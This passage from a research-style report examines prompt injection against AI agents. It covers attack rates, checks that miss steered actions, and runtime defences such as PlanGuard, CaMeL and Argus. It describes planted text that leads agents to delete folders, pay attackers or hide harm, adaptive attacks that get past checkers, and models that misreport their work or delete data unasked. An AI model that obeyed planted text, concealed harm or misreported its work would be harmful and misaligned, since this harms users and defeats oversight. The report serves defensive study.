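Coding was the safest setting in the original competition, and Fable 5.1 failed only 0.3% of the time in that setting on the newer benchmark. Against a trained attacker, the same model failed in more than half of attempts. Anthropic considers this attacker far better placed than a real one, which normally couldn't practise on the victim's exact task or try 200 times unnoticed. That is a fair objection to the absolute rates, but the contrast with the benchmark remains, and a low benchmark score may only mean that nobody has yet written the right attack.

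The ranking of models also changed. Opus 5 was harder to beat than Sonnet 5 in the July results (2.0% versus 5.9% within 15 attempts), but much easier for both versions of Shade to beat. A company choosing a model by its benchmark score could therefore pick the one that is easier for a determined attacker to beat.

Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 by the stronger Shade came when Opus 4.8, an older model, was answering in its place. Classifiers meant to prevent misuse by users sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, and this exposed users to attacks by outsiders. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But the classifiers may have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted every attack if it had answered all the requests itself.

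When Anthropic added probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions, the stronger Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

These tests also help answer the question about reasoning that the competition left open. In coding, reasoning cut the stronger Shade's success rate against Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47%, but against Opus 5 the rate was slightly higher with reasoning (90.93%) than without it (84.94%). In computer use, reasoning helped both models resist attacks. Attacks generally succeeded much less often there, and only 2 of 2,800 worked on Fable 5.1.

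Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model of this kind. Anthropic announced its successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Whether newer models still hide the harm

Neither company mentions concealment when reporting these injection results. A low success rate could mean that the agent rarely did harm. If the test still required a clean answer, it could also mean that the agent often did harm but left a clue in its answer. The two readings differed about fourfold for Opus 4.5 in the competition. Outsiders need both factors in the formula to know which reading is right.

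Tests of honesty in final reports give some indirect evidence of whether an agent would disclose harm. OpenAI selected coding tasks likely to lead a model to misrepresent its work, for example by reporting checks it hadn't run. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the agent needed a search tool that wasn't available, and Sol omitted this fact ten times as often as Astra. A model that reports its own failures more honestly may also be more likely to mention an unexpected deletion.

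In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.1) falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier Claude models. But it was more likely than recent ones to assert something it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to and the harm seemed low. An attacker who writes the agent's reply in advance makes a similar request, but with much less authority than a developer. None of these honesty tests included such an attacker, so they don't measure how often a current model would repeat the attacker's version of events to the user.

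## Why occasional checks miss a steered agent

A user who can't rely on the agent's final message needs other checks. Most organisations have several, but each covers a single moment, and planted text can enter the agent's context at any other time. Continuous verification means checking every consequential action against the authorised task when the agent takes it. The table lists five checks that are more common than continuous verification.

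| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login | The agent has valid credentials | How the agent uses them |
| Tool installation | The tool looked safe that day | Later changes to the tool, and whatever the agent reads through it |
| Approval prompt | The user accepted the command on the screen | The text that led the agent to propose it |
| Final answer | What the agent reports | Anything it leaves out or misdescribes |
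| Log review | Which tool calls ran | Why they ran, and any chance to stop them |

The assistant in the urgent-email example would probably pass all five. It had valid credentials and an approved mail tool, and few mail assistants would ask permission to mark a message as read. Its summary and log looked normal.

### What can change between a check and an act

Checks at login and installation go out of date. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national agencies warn that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. In their hypothetical example, a customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts. An attacker then takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, which keeps using its old permissions to reach customers'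 accounts.

An inspection at installation can catch a tool that is already malicious. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found malicious or manipulative tool definitions in 5.5% of them. But Invariant Labs and Fogel described servers that supplied harmless tool descriptions at first and changed them later. An inspection before the change would have found nothing wrong.

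The gap between a check and an action can also be only seconds long. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file, an attacker swaps the file, and the program opens the substitute. Browser agents have the same weakness because the page can change after the model reads it and before the agent acts.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a precise condition. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks at it, s₂ its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the button or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

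s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

In one test, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks. The button hasn't moved, and the agent's reasoning was correct for the page it saw.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. Every agent failed on at least one of three types of change (moving buttons, changing values and expiring codes), and most failed on all three. Agents that selected a button by its identity in the page often coped when the layout moved, but agents that clicked at screen coordinates did not. Neither design handled changing values. The researchers set the timing on their own pages, so the results show that the gap exists and can cause errors, but not how often it causes them in ordinary browsing.

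The page's owner can carry out this kind of attack without steering the model, by changing the page in the gap between the agent reading it and acting on it. A reviewer who finds the agent's plan sensible therefore can't be sure the action will be sensible too. Jiang and colleagues reduce the gap to around a tenth of a second by checking for changes just before the agent acts. Asking a person to approve the action could widen the gap, because the page can change while the request is waiting.

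Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for similar gaps between tool calls, where one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. They examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two calls and judged that 56 contained a possible gap. Their automatic detector, which used only tool descriptions and not the user's request, found just 25% of the gaps in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in plans produced by an agent running GPT-4o. Many of the 56 gaps may be hard to exploit, because an attacker would have to make the right change before the later call, and the average interval in one environment was 1.7 seconds.

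These are the only two papers on the subject in the *Balkanization* review, so the evidence is thin.

### How people respond to approval prompts

An approval prompt is better timed than a login check because it appears just before the agent acts, but it works only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

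In a controlled study in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

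Anthropic published the study to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to get the agent to propose a plausible one. The decline over a session is suggestive, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner.

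According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue.

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may read plans more closely, or they may disagree with them more often, since a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted. But users approve a plan before the agent has read most of the outside content it will encounter while carrying it out. Text planted in that content can change the agent's later actions without changing the approved plan.

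Even a careful user also has little information to judge by, because the approval prompt shows a command but usually not the email or web page that led the agent to propose it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests that agents should preview which files or resources an action will affect. It also hypothesises, for later work to test, that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review approval requests less closely.

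### Why a log of actions doesn't reveal the cause

Suppose a log records that an agent deleted a database table called customers_old. At least three histories could lead to that entry:

- The user asked the agent to delete the table.
- The user asked the agent to free some space, and the agent wrongly guessed that nobody needed the table.
- The agent read a support ticket in which an attacker had described the table as retired.

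The same account makes the same tool call in all three. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a similar problem in a hypothetical case, where an attacker uses a purchasing agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies note that the resulting audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

The agent's context before the deletion would distinguish the three cases. It would contain a request to delete the table in the first, the ticket in the third, and neither in the second.

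*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined how much an investigator can establish from different records, using 64 actions from saved runs of agents in AgentDojo's simulated bank. In one run, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited "in-3" as the basis for the payment. The tool log alone showed that the account number had appeared in the bill. But an investigator would need the user's original request to find out whether the user had also mentioned that number, and a table matching the agent's labels to its records to find out what "in-3" referred to.

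The researchers then had language models act as investigators. Without the table, Anthropic's Sonnet correctly found every earlier place where the value had appeared. In 28 cases, identifying the source the agent had cited required the table, but Sonnet named a source without it in 26 of them and guessed right in 22. A company that tested such a tool only for accuracy could easily mistake lucky guesses for evidence.

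Even a verified citation is only the agent's account of its reasons. In four of Yun and colleagues' development runs, GPT-5.4 mini took an unauthorised action after reading planted text, but never included the document containing that text in its stated basis for the action. Four runs on one task are too few to generalise from, but they illustrate why a record of what the agent read is better evidence than a record of what it cited.

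Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, an opinion article by a threat-management director in the defence industry, proposes saving the agent's chain of thought where nobody can alter it. This would help with some errors, but Russinovich found that a model could quote a planted sentence in its reasoning and then adopt it. An investigator who saw only the reasoning might therefore attribute the attacker's idea to the agent.

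### What a useful record would contain

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, lists what to record about each tool call: the tool, its definition, the arguments, the result, and whatever later used that result. An organisation investigating steering would also need the full context before the call and the source of each piece of text in that context.

An auditor needs different parts of this record to answer different questions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an action involving a reservation, where the agent may have chosen the tool because of a policy document but taken the reservation number from somewhere else. An auditor who traced only the tool choice could find that it followed the policy and miss a false number.

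ASD's ACSC and its partners note that long reasoning chains and large contexts produce huge, repetitive logs, which makes it hard to extract anything useful. Much of the repetition is avoidable, because each prompt usually begins with a copy of the previous one. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, saving the whole context at every step would store about 10 million tokens. Saving only the additions would store 200,000, and an investigator could still reconstruct every step.

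That method fails if the program compacts (shortens) the context and nobody saves the original. *LMLineage* (2026) cites a publicly reported incident in which an assistant deleted business emails after compaction had removed an instruction not to delete anything. There was no objective way to tell what else had been lost. The incident may be Yue's mailbox case, which it closely resembles. For the method to work, the program would have to save the context before and after each compaction.

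The agent must also be unable to change the record. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an agent installs software updates, and someone asks it to clean up the firewall logs too. Its broad permissions allow this. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

Even with complete records, it can be unclear whether an agent took an unauthorised action. Yun and colleagues had complete records of 694 simulated banking runs and applied fixed rules to decide whether each contained an unauthorised action. The rules left 277 unresolved.

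### How many organisations can see what their agents do

Four surveys, each paid for by a security vendor, asked companies how closely they watch their agents. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, ran one for Cequence Security, and SecurityInfoWatch reported on it in *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. The Cloud Security Alliance ran the other three: *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) for Token Security, a February 2026 survey for Strata Identity, and one for Zenity, announced in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

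| Sponsor | Respondents | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees; published August 2026 | 32.2% can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes; 34.2% check authorisation at the moment of action |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals; January 2026 | 59% monitor periodically; 11% automatically block out-of-scope actions |
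| Strata Identity | 285 IT and security professionals; September–October 2025 | 21% keep a real-time inventory of agents; 28% can reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system across all environments |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals; September and November 2025 | 16% are highly confident they can detect threats specific to agents |

In EMA's survey, nearly 55% of respondents would need hours and manual work to contain an out-of-scope action, and 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of a particular agent's actions over the past 30 days. Seven organisations usually learned of out-of-scope actions first from a customer or partner, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

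All four sponsors benefit from alarming results, and the sponsors of the Cloud Security Alliance's surveys helped to write the questions. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. In both the Cequence and Token surveys, 65% of organisations reported an incident. Over half of the incidents in the Cequence survey were near-misses that caused no damage, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) states that nobody in the Token survey reported an incident without material impact. The two surveys probably defined "incident" differently, but it is still surprising that no Token respondent reported a harmless one.

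Comparing confidence with experience is more useful because it doesn't depend on a definition of harm. In the Token survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year. If both percentages cover the full sample, at least half of the respondents are in both groups. Some of them may have become confident because they found the unknown agents.

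Across the surveys, most organisations don't check agents' actions as they happen. The surveys can't show how many organisations have missed a steered agent, because an organisation can only report what it has noticed. The survey questions are also mainly about agents exceeding their scope or permissions, but a steered agent can stay within both.

### Ten steered actions in a million

Checking every action instead would produce many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, and ten of them are steered. A detector catches 95% of steered actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These rates are invented, but they would be good for a detector of this kind.

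On an average day, the detector would correctly flag 9.5 actions and wrongly flag 1% of 999,990, or about 10,000. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

P(steered | alarm) = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.095%,

or about one in 1,050. If each alarm took two minutes to review, the company would need about 334 hours of work a day, more than 40 people working full time. They would also be reviewing a long series of false alarms, much like Anthropic's testers after their fiftieth harmless prompt.

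The table shows how much various improvements would help.

| Change | Alarms a day | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,009 | 1 in 1,054 |
| Catch all ten steered actions | 10,010 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1% | 1,009 | 1 in 106 |
| Require a second, independent detector to agree | 109 | 1 in 12 |
| Check only the 10,000 most consequential actions | 109 | 1 in 12 |

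Catching more attacks barely changes the workload, because almost all of the alarms come from ordinary actions. Reducing false alarms helps far more. The best results, in the last two rows, depend on generous assumptions. Two detectors are rarely independent, since an unusual but harmless action may well trigger both. The last row also assumes that all ten steered actions are among the 10,000 checked, but a company would probably choose to check deletions and payments and leave out marking an email as read.

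If the system responds to alarms automatically, for instance by blocking the action and letting the agent try another way, nobody has to read 10,000 alarms. But the errors would still affect the agents' users. If each harmless action independently had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a task with 100 such actions would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

### Whether missing verification is the cause

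Some security writers go further and treat the lack of continuous verification as the main reason agents cause damage. A post sponsored by the company QA on the website of ISACA, an association for IT auditors, argues that the only audit that matters is one that can stop the action. It points out that an agent can delete a production database in seconds, before any audit exists.

People tend to notice mass deletions quickly, as Crane did at PocketOS, but a periodic review comes too late to prevent them. Without a record of the context, the review may not reveal the cause either. A third of EMA's respondents could contain an action within minutes, but even they would have been too slow for a deletion that took nine seconds.

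People may never notice subtler changes. *The Authority Gap* describes a hypothetical agent that manages titanium production for aircraft. Text planted in a maintenance bulletin leads it to alter the cooling rate slightly, and the metal passes inspection but has hidden weaknesses that emerge in flight. Cyera's collection includes 23 real incidents of silently corrupted data, with no known attacker, so agents can evidently do quieter damage than deleting a database. When a change is this hard to notice, a check at the time of the action may be the only one anyone makes.

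Missing verification is only one of the causes. A successful attack also needs planted text that reaches the agent, a model that acts on it, and credentials that allow the harm. At PocketOS, where no attacker is known, a token limited to managing web domains would have prevented the deletion even without any checks.

A checker might also have approved the deletion if it relied on the agent's wrong guess about the volume. To catch the mistake, it would have needed its own information about which systems used the volume. Reasoning hijacking is even harder to catch, because the action can be the kind the user asked for.

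### What national agencies recommend

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance with ASD's ACSC on 1 May. The other authors were the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Several of their recommendations address the gaps described above:

- Verify identity and authorisation for each request while the agent is running, using a central service that applies the organisation's policy.
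- Record which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved.
- Compare the agent's reports with system logs, using several independent monitoring systems.
- Require human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and let the system's designers or operators decide which actions these are, not the agent.

The agencies also tell organisations to align their controls with the Zero Trust Architecture guidance from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under zero trust, a user or program isn't trusted merely because it is inside the network. According to QA's post, this is necessary for agents but insufficient if it stops at verifying identity, because steering doesn't change an agent's identity or credentials. The joint guidance partly addresses this problem by asking for authorisation on every request. But a policy that allows a mail assistant to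 mark messages as read would also allow the steered call in the urgent-email example, unless it takes account of the user's task.

The guidance also recommends monitoring for goal drift by comparing the agent's current objectives with an approved baseline. This could catch goal hijacking, but it would probably miss an agent that keeps its original goal and applies false criteria. The guidance includes no measurements of how well any of these controls work, and it acknowledges that methods for evaluating agent security are still immature.

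For now, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But in EMA's survey, published three months after that advice, 29.2% of respondents were already using agents in security operations.

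## Checking each action as it is taken, and limiting what it can destroy

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise notes.txt and then delete the folder "tmp". An attacker has added text to the notes. After reading them, the agent issues a call to delete "records", a folder of client files. Its account has permission to do this. A runtime check intercepts the call before it runs and decides whether the user authorised it.

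The methods differ mainly in what information the checker receives. Most don't show it the notes, so that the planted text can't also steer the checker.

### Comparing the call with a plan

PlanGuard, which Gong and Deng developed, gives a second model only the user's request I and the list of tools T. This planner writes a set of expected actions, S = P(I, T). For the request above, the set would be

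S = {read_file("notes.txt"), delete_folder("tmp")}.

PlanGuard compares each call the agent proposes with S:

- If the tool and the arguments both match an entry, the call runs.
- If the tool isn't in the set, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, another model, the intent verifier, decides whether the difference is harmless.

The third rule covers the deletion of "records". The verifier receives the request, the plan, the proposed call and the agent's reasoning. It should find that "records" isn't another way of writing "tmp" and block the call.

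PlanGuard needs the verifier because agents often don't reproduce a plan exactly. The planner might write a date as "last_week" where the agent writes "lastweek". In Gong and Deng's tests, exact matching alone raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one group and 38% in the other. The verifier cut these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

An attacker might also be able to manipulate the verifier, because it reads the agent's reasoning, which Russinovich found can repeat planted text. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker would struggle to fit text aimed at the verifier into a tool's arguments, where dates and ID numbers have strict formats. They didn't test this, and their claim doesn't cover text that reaches the verifier through the agent's reasoning.

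### Sending a refused call back for correction

AgentVisor puts a checking model between the agent and its tools. The checker receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a trimmed history of earlier calls, with short summaries of their results. It doesn't receive the notes. It applies three tests in order:

1. **Suitability:** may this assistant use this tool at all?
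2. **Taint:** does the purpose of the call follow from the user's request, or from a legitimate earlier step?
3. **Integrity:** do the arguments match what the user named?

Deleting "records" would pass the first test and perhaps the second, because the user did ask for a deletion. It should fail the third.

The checker then returns a structured message that names the failed test, explains the problem, sets conditions and restates the user's goal. The agent gets one chance to propose a better call, in this case deleting "tmp". In one of *AgentVisor*'s experiments with indirect injection, agents completed 66.67% of their tasks when they had this chance to correct calls, compared with 13.33% when the checker only blocked them.

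The corrected call runs without a second check. In the paper's formula, the agent writes that call from the trimmed history rather than the raw notes, which makes a second hijack less likely. A developer who left the notes in the agent's context at this point would lose that protection.

### Enforcing limits in the operating system

A coding agent may delete files by running a script whose name gives no hint that it deletes anything, rather than by calling a tool named delete_folder. A checker that receives only the command would then have to work out what the script does.

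Argus, the system described in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, works below the level of tools. A program that wants to delete a local file has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system call. Argus attaches to the Linux kernel and intercepts these calls from the agent and every program it starts. It handles the deletion in five steps:

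1. It records the user's request at the point of entry, such as the terminal, so text from a web page can't pass as a request.
2. A model that receives only the request lists the files it names and what the user wants done with them. Ordinary code discards any target that doesn't appear word for word in the request, and any right to modify or delete that the user's words don't support.
3. When a program tries to delete a file that existed before the session, the kernel stops the program before the deletion takes effect.
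4. Argus looks for a matching right, first by the file's name and then by its full path. If it finds none, an auditing model reviews the operation and can allow it only with a confidence of at least 0.7.
5. If the answer is no, Argus kills the program that tried to delete the file. The agent sees that its command failed and can continue with the task. After ten such interventions, Argus shuts the agent down.

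The request authorises the agent to delete "tmp" but not "records". Asking an agent to read a file doesn't authorise it to delete the file, even though the user's own account could do both.

The rules still leave some ways to destroy data. Argus lets the agent modify any file in its working directory, so if "records" is there, a steered agent could overwrite the client files with blanks. Argus also checks network traffic by its destination, so it can't distinguish a request to delete a cloud database from a harmless request to the same permitted address. The deletion at PocketOS was a request to a cloud service.

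### Decoys that raise an alarm

A decoy is a file, credential or tool that no legitimate task needs. If an agent uses it, the system raises an alarm. *How do I verify an AI agent hasn't been hijacked*, by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, points out that this works without anyone having to know whether an attacker or an error was responsible.

In the deletion example, the owner could put a decoy folder next to "records" that sets off an alarm when touched. If the planted text told the agent to delete everything in the directory, the agent would probably touch the decoy, though it might delete "records" first. If the text named only "records", the alarm would not go off.

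*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys against agents trying to export protected records from a mock server. These agents were the attackers, not assistants that had been steered. In two early sessions, the server also had a page that leaked a real access key, and both times the agent ignored the decoys and used the real key.

Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the server, with 20 sessions each.

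| Version of the server | Sessions with records exported | Sessions in which the agent was cut off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page leaks a real key | 20 | 0 |
| Page removed | 0 | 0 |
| Page supplies a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

All of the prevention came from removing the leak. The decoy key added a way to identify the attacking agent and cut it off. The study used one small model and one server, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but its lesson about where to place a decoy is plausible. At PocketOS, a decoy token would have helped most if it had replaced the real token that the agent found. If both had been there, the agent could have skipped the decoy and used the real one.

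*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes decoy tools with names such as "admin_shell", and treats any call to one as a confirmed injection because no harmless request would lead an agent to use it. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, however, a legitimate agent with the correct key in its prompt still fetched the decoy key, preferred it and lost its access. Tracebit also acknowledges that a company's approved coding agents will eventually set off a decoy. An alarm is therefore good evidence that an agent has left its task, but weaker evidence that somebody steered it. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to reverse, such as suspending the agent's access for 15 minutes.

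### Keeping untrusted text out of planning

The methods above check the agent's actions after it has read the notes. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead keeps the notes away from the planning model. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from outside content when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and labels each extracted value. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against security policies.

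For the deletion request, the program might be:

```
notes = read_file("notes.txt")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this text", notes)
delete_folder("tmp")
```

The planted text can alter the summary, but it can't add a deletion to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before any model read the notes. If the program took a folder's name from the notes, the label on that name would record its source, and a policy could block the deletion.

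This protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In an experiment in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. Three agents handled the task, each with its own CaMeL. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. Its privileged model therefore read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address.

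Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels. The first carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The second carries data that the receiving agent's planner never reads. They note that the interpreter can still miss some indirect dependencies, for example when untrusted data decides whether the program changes a variable.

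AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, is more flexible because its main agent can plan one step at a time. To read the notes, the main agent first declares the format of the answer, such as a single text field called "summary". A short-lived worker agent reads the notes and returns an answer in that format, and the raw text never enters the main agent's context. If the worker tries to delete "records", a validator checks whether the call fits the user's request. The validator receives the request and a list of earlier calls, but no tool results. If it rejects the call, another model removes from the notes any text that looks like instructions, and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of times.

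Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the text field leaves a narrow opening for a steered worker to pass an instruction to the main agent in the summary. The validator checks only the workers' calls, so if the main agent followed the instruction and deleted "records", nothing in AgentSys would check the deletion.

CapLite closes this opening at the cost of flexibility. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, have a model commit to a list of writes (actions that change something) before it reads any outside content. Let q be the user's request and G(q) the set of values stated in it. Ordinary code allows a write only if two conditions hold:

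- The write is next on the committed list.
- Every argument that determines whom or what it affects is in G(q), or the user has confirmed it.

"Records" isn't in G(q), so the deletion can't run even if the notes lead the model to propose it. The attacker can still influence which files the agent reads, the wording of messages, some dates and times, and the final answer.

Xu and colleagues built CapLite after finding that small models write poor security rules for themselves. They tested 15 open models, 13 of them small, with defences that enforce a policy or program written by the agent's own model. Progent let through 676 of 13,935 attacks, and its policies blocked 25–77% of the writes that agents attempted under attack. CaMeL let through only 20 attacks, but with one model 68% of its programs wouldn't run. PlanGuard also depends on a plan written by a model. Gong and Deng tested it with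 a single model, a large one, so it might do worse with a small one.

### What the tests found

The table gives the main result for each measured defence. Figures for completed tasks come from runs without an attack, except those for Argus, which come from runs under attack.

| Defence | Benchmark and model | Attack success | Tasks completed | Cost | Attacks tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
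| PlanGuard | InjecAgent; DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8% → 0% | Not reported; 1.49% false alarms | Extra model calls, not measured | Fixed |
| AgentVisor | AgentDojo; GPT-4o | 45.14% → 0.69% | 85% → 85% | 1.4 times as long, or 1.7 under attack | Fixed, and one adaptive test |
| Argus | ORBIT; average of four models | 54.5% → 25.9% | 98.4% → 97.8% | 0.02 seconds to start; delay per action not reported | Mostly fixed; six adaptive scenarios |
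| CaMeL | AgentDojo; GPT-4o-mini | 30.66% → 0% | 63.54% → 29.97% | 7.4 times as many tokens | Fixed |
| AgentSys | AgentDojo; GPT-4o-mini | 30.66% → 0.78% | 63.54% → 64.36% | 4 times as many tokens | Fixed, and two adaptive tests |
| CapLite | AgentDojo; average of 15 open models | 16.66% → 0% | 59.4% → 28.1% | 0.6 times as many tokens | Fixed, and two adaptive tests |

A fixed attack uses text written without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed to get past it. Adaptive testing has overturned many reported results in this field, so an attack success rate near zero on fixed attacks is weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker.

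Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on an agent they had told to carry out any command in a tool's results, which makes the fall to zero more impressive. But InjecAgent has 17 tools for users and 62 for attackers, so most attacks probably called a tool that wasn't in the plan, and PlanGuard's second rule blocks those calls automatically. The result is much weaker evidence that PlanGuard would stop the deletion of "records", where the tool is right and only the argument is wrong.

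AgentVisor's row shows the most effective of seven fixed attacks. The other six succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence. In the adaptive test, the attacker's text told the checker to skip its security check, and no attack succeeded. That test isn't very demanding, because the checker never reads the content where the attacker plants the text. A better test would target what the checker does read, such as the arguments and the summaries of earlier results.

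Wen and colleagues also tested AgentSys against harder, adaptive attacks. Text designed to slip an extra entry into the worker's form raised the attack success rate from 0.78% to 1.43%. When another model kept rewriting the attack after each failure, the rate rose to 2.06% overall and 6.94% on banking tasks. AgentSys still blocked most attacks, but on some tasks it would be considerably weaker against a persistent attacker than the main result suggests.

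CapLite's result of zero successful attacks is easier to trust because code enforces its two conditions, whatever the model has read. Two attacks aimed at CapLite's design also failed, in 168 and 104 attempts. But the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with CapLite as without it. In 43% of its failures when there was no attack, the committed list left out a write that the task needed.

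#### Argus by model

ORBIT, the benchmark that Argus's developers built, has agents run real shell commands. It counts an attack as successful if it works in any of five runs, which makes the test stricter than most.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | With Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
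| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The 38.9% for GPT-5.1 seems to include 15 attacks on the monitoring system that the other totals leave out. Recalculating it from the published results for each type of attack gives 44.1%, which raises the four-model average with Argus from 25.9% to 27.2%.

Argus worked best against attacks that produced unusual system activity, and it stopped every command-execution attack on GPT-5.1. But attacks that sent information out through searches still succeeded 80% of the time on that model, because ordinary work involves the same system calls.

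Six attack scenarios tested Argus's authorisation rules. On GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2, three of the six attacks succeeded both with and without Argus. With Argus, successes rose from two to three on Sonnet 4.6 and fell from three to none on Opus 4.7. Six scenarios are too few for precise rates, but the results give little reason to think Argus would stop an attacker who knew its rules. Other attacks tried to shut Argus down, but none succeeded.

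The separate right to delete is a sensible design, but these results don't measure how well it works, because none of ORBIT's nine types of attack has deletion as its stated aim.

#### CaMeL in four settings

Researchers have tested CaMeL more widely than the other defences, and its results vary a great deal.

| Test | Attack success | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues: GPT-4o-mini | 30.66% → 0% | 63.54% → 29.97% |
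| Xu and colleagues: 15 open models | 16.66% → 0.14% | 59.4% → 24.9% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues: five models in multi-agent systems | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower, on a different benchmark |
| Argus's developers: GPT-5.1 on ORBIT | 97.3% → 45.2% | 98.4% → 77.0% |

The loss of useful work seems to shrink as models improve. For the two strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it averaged 13.4 points. Adding the second channel between agents increased that loss by less than one point and cut successful attacks from 0.2% to zero across all five models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo from CaMeL's original evaluation, more than twice the rate with GPT-4o-mini.

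The first three tests used fixed attacks, which are becoming too easy to resist. None of the 949 attacks in the multi-agent test worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may be due more to the benchmark than to the model.

CaMeL did much worse on ORBIT. Part of the reason may be that 15 of the 126 attacks were in the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, but these can explain at most 12 of the 45 percentage points. ORBIT's agent also works through shell commands, and a single command can do many things, so a program that controls only the order of commands may offer less protection. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, who had to adapt CaMeL to their own benchmark.

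*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that filter content or add warnings to the prompt, because its model has to write long programs.

### Permissions that cover only the task

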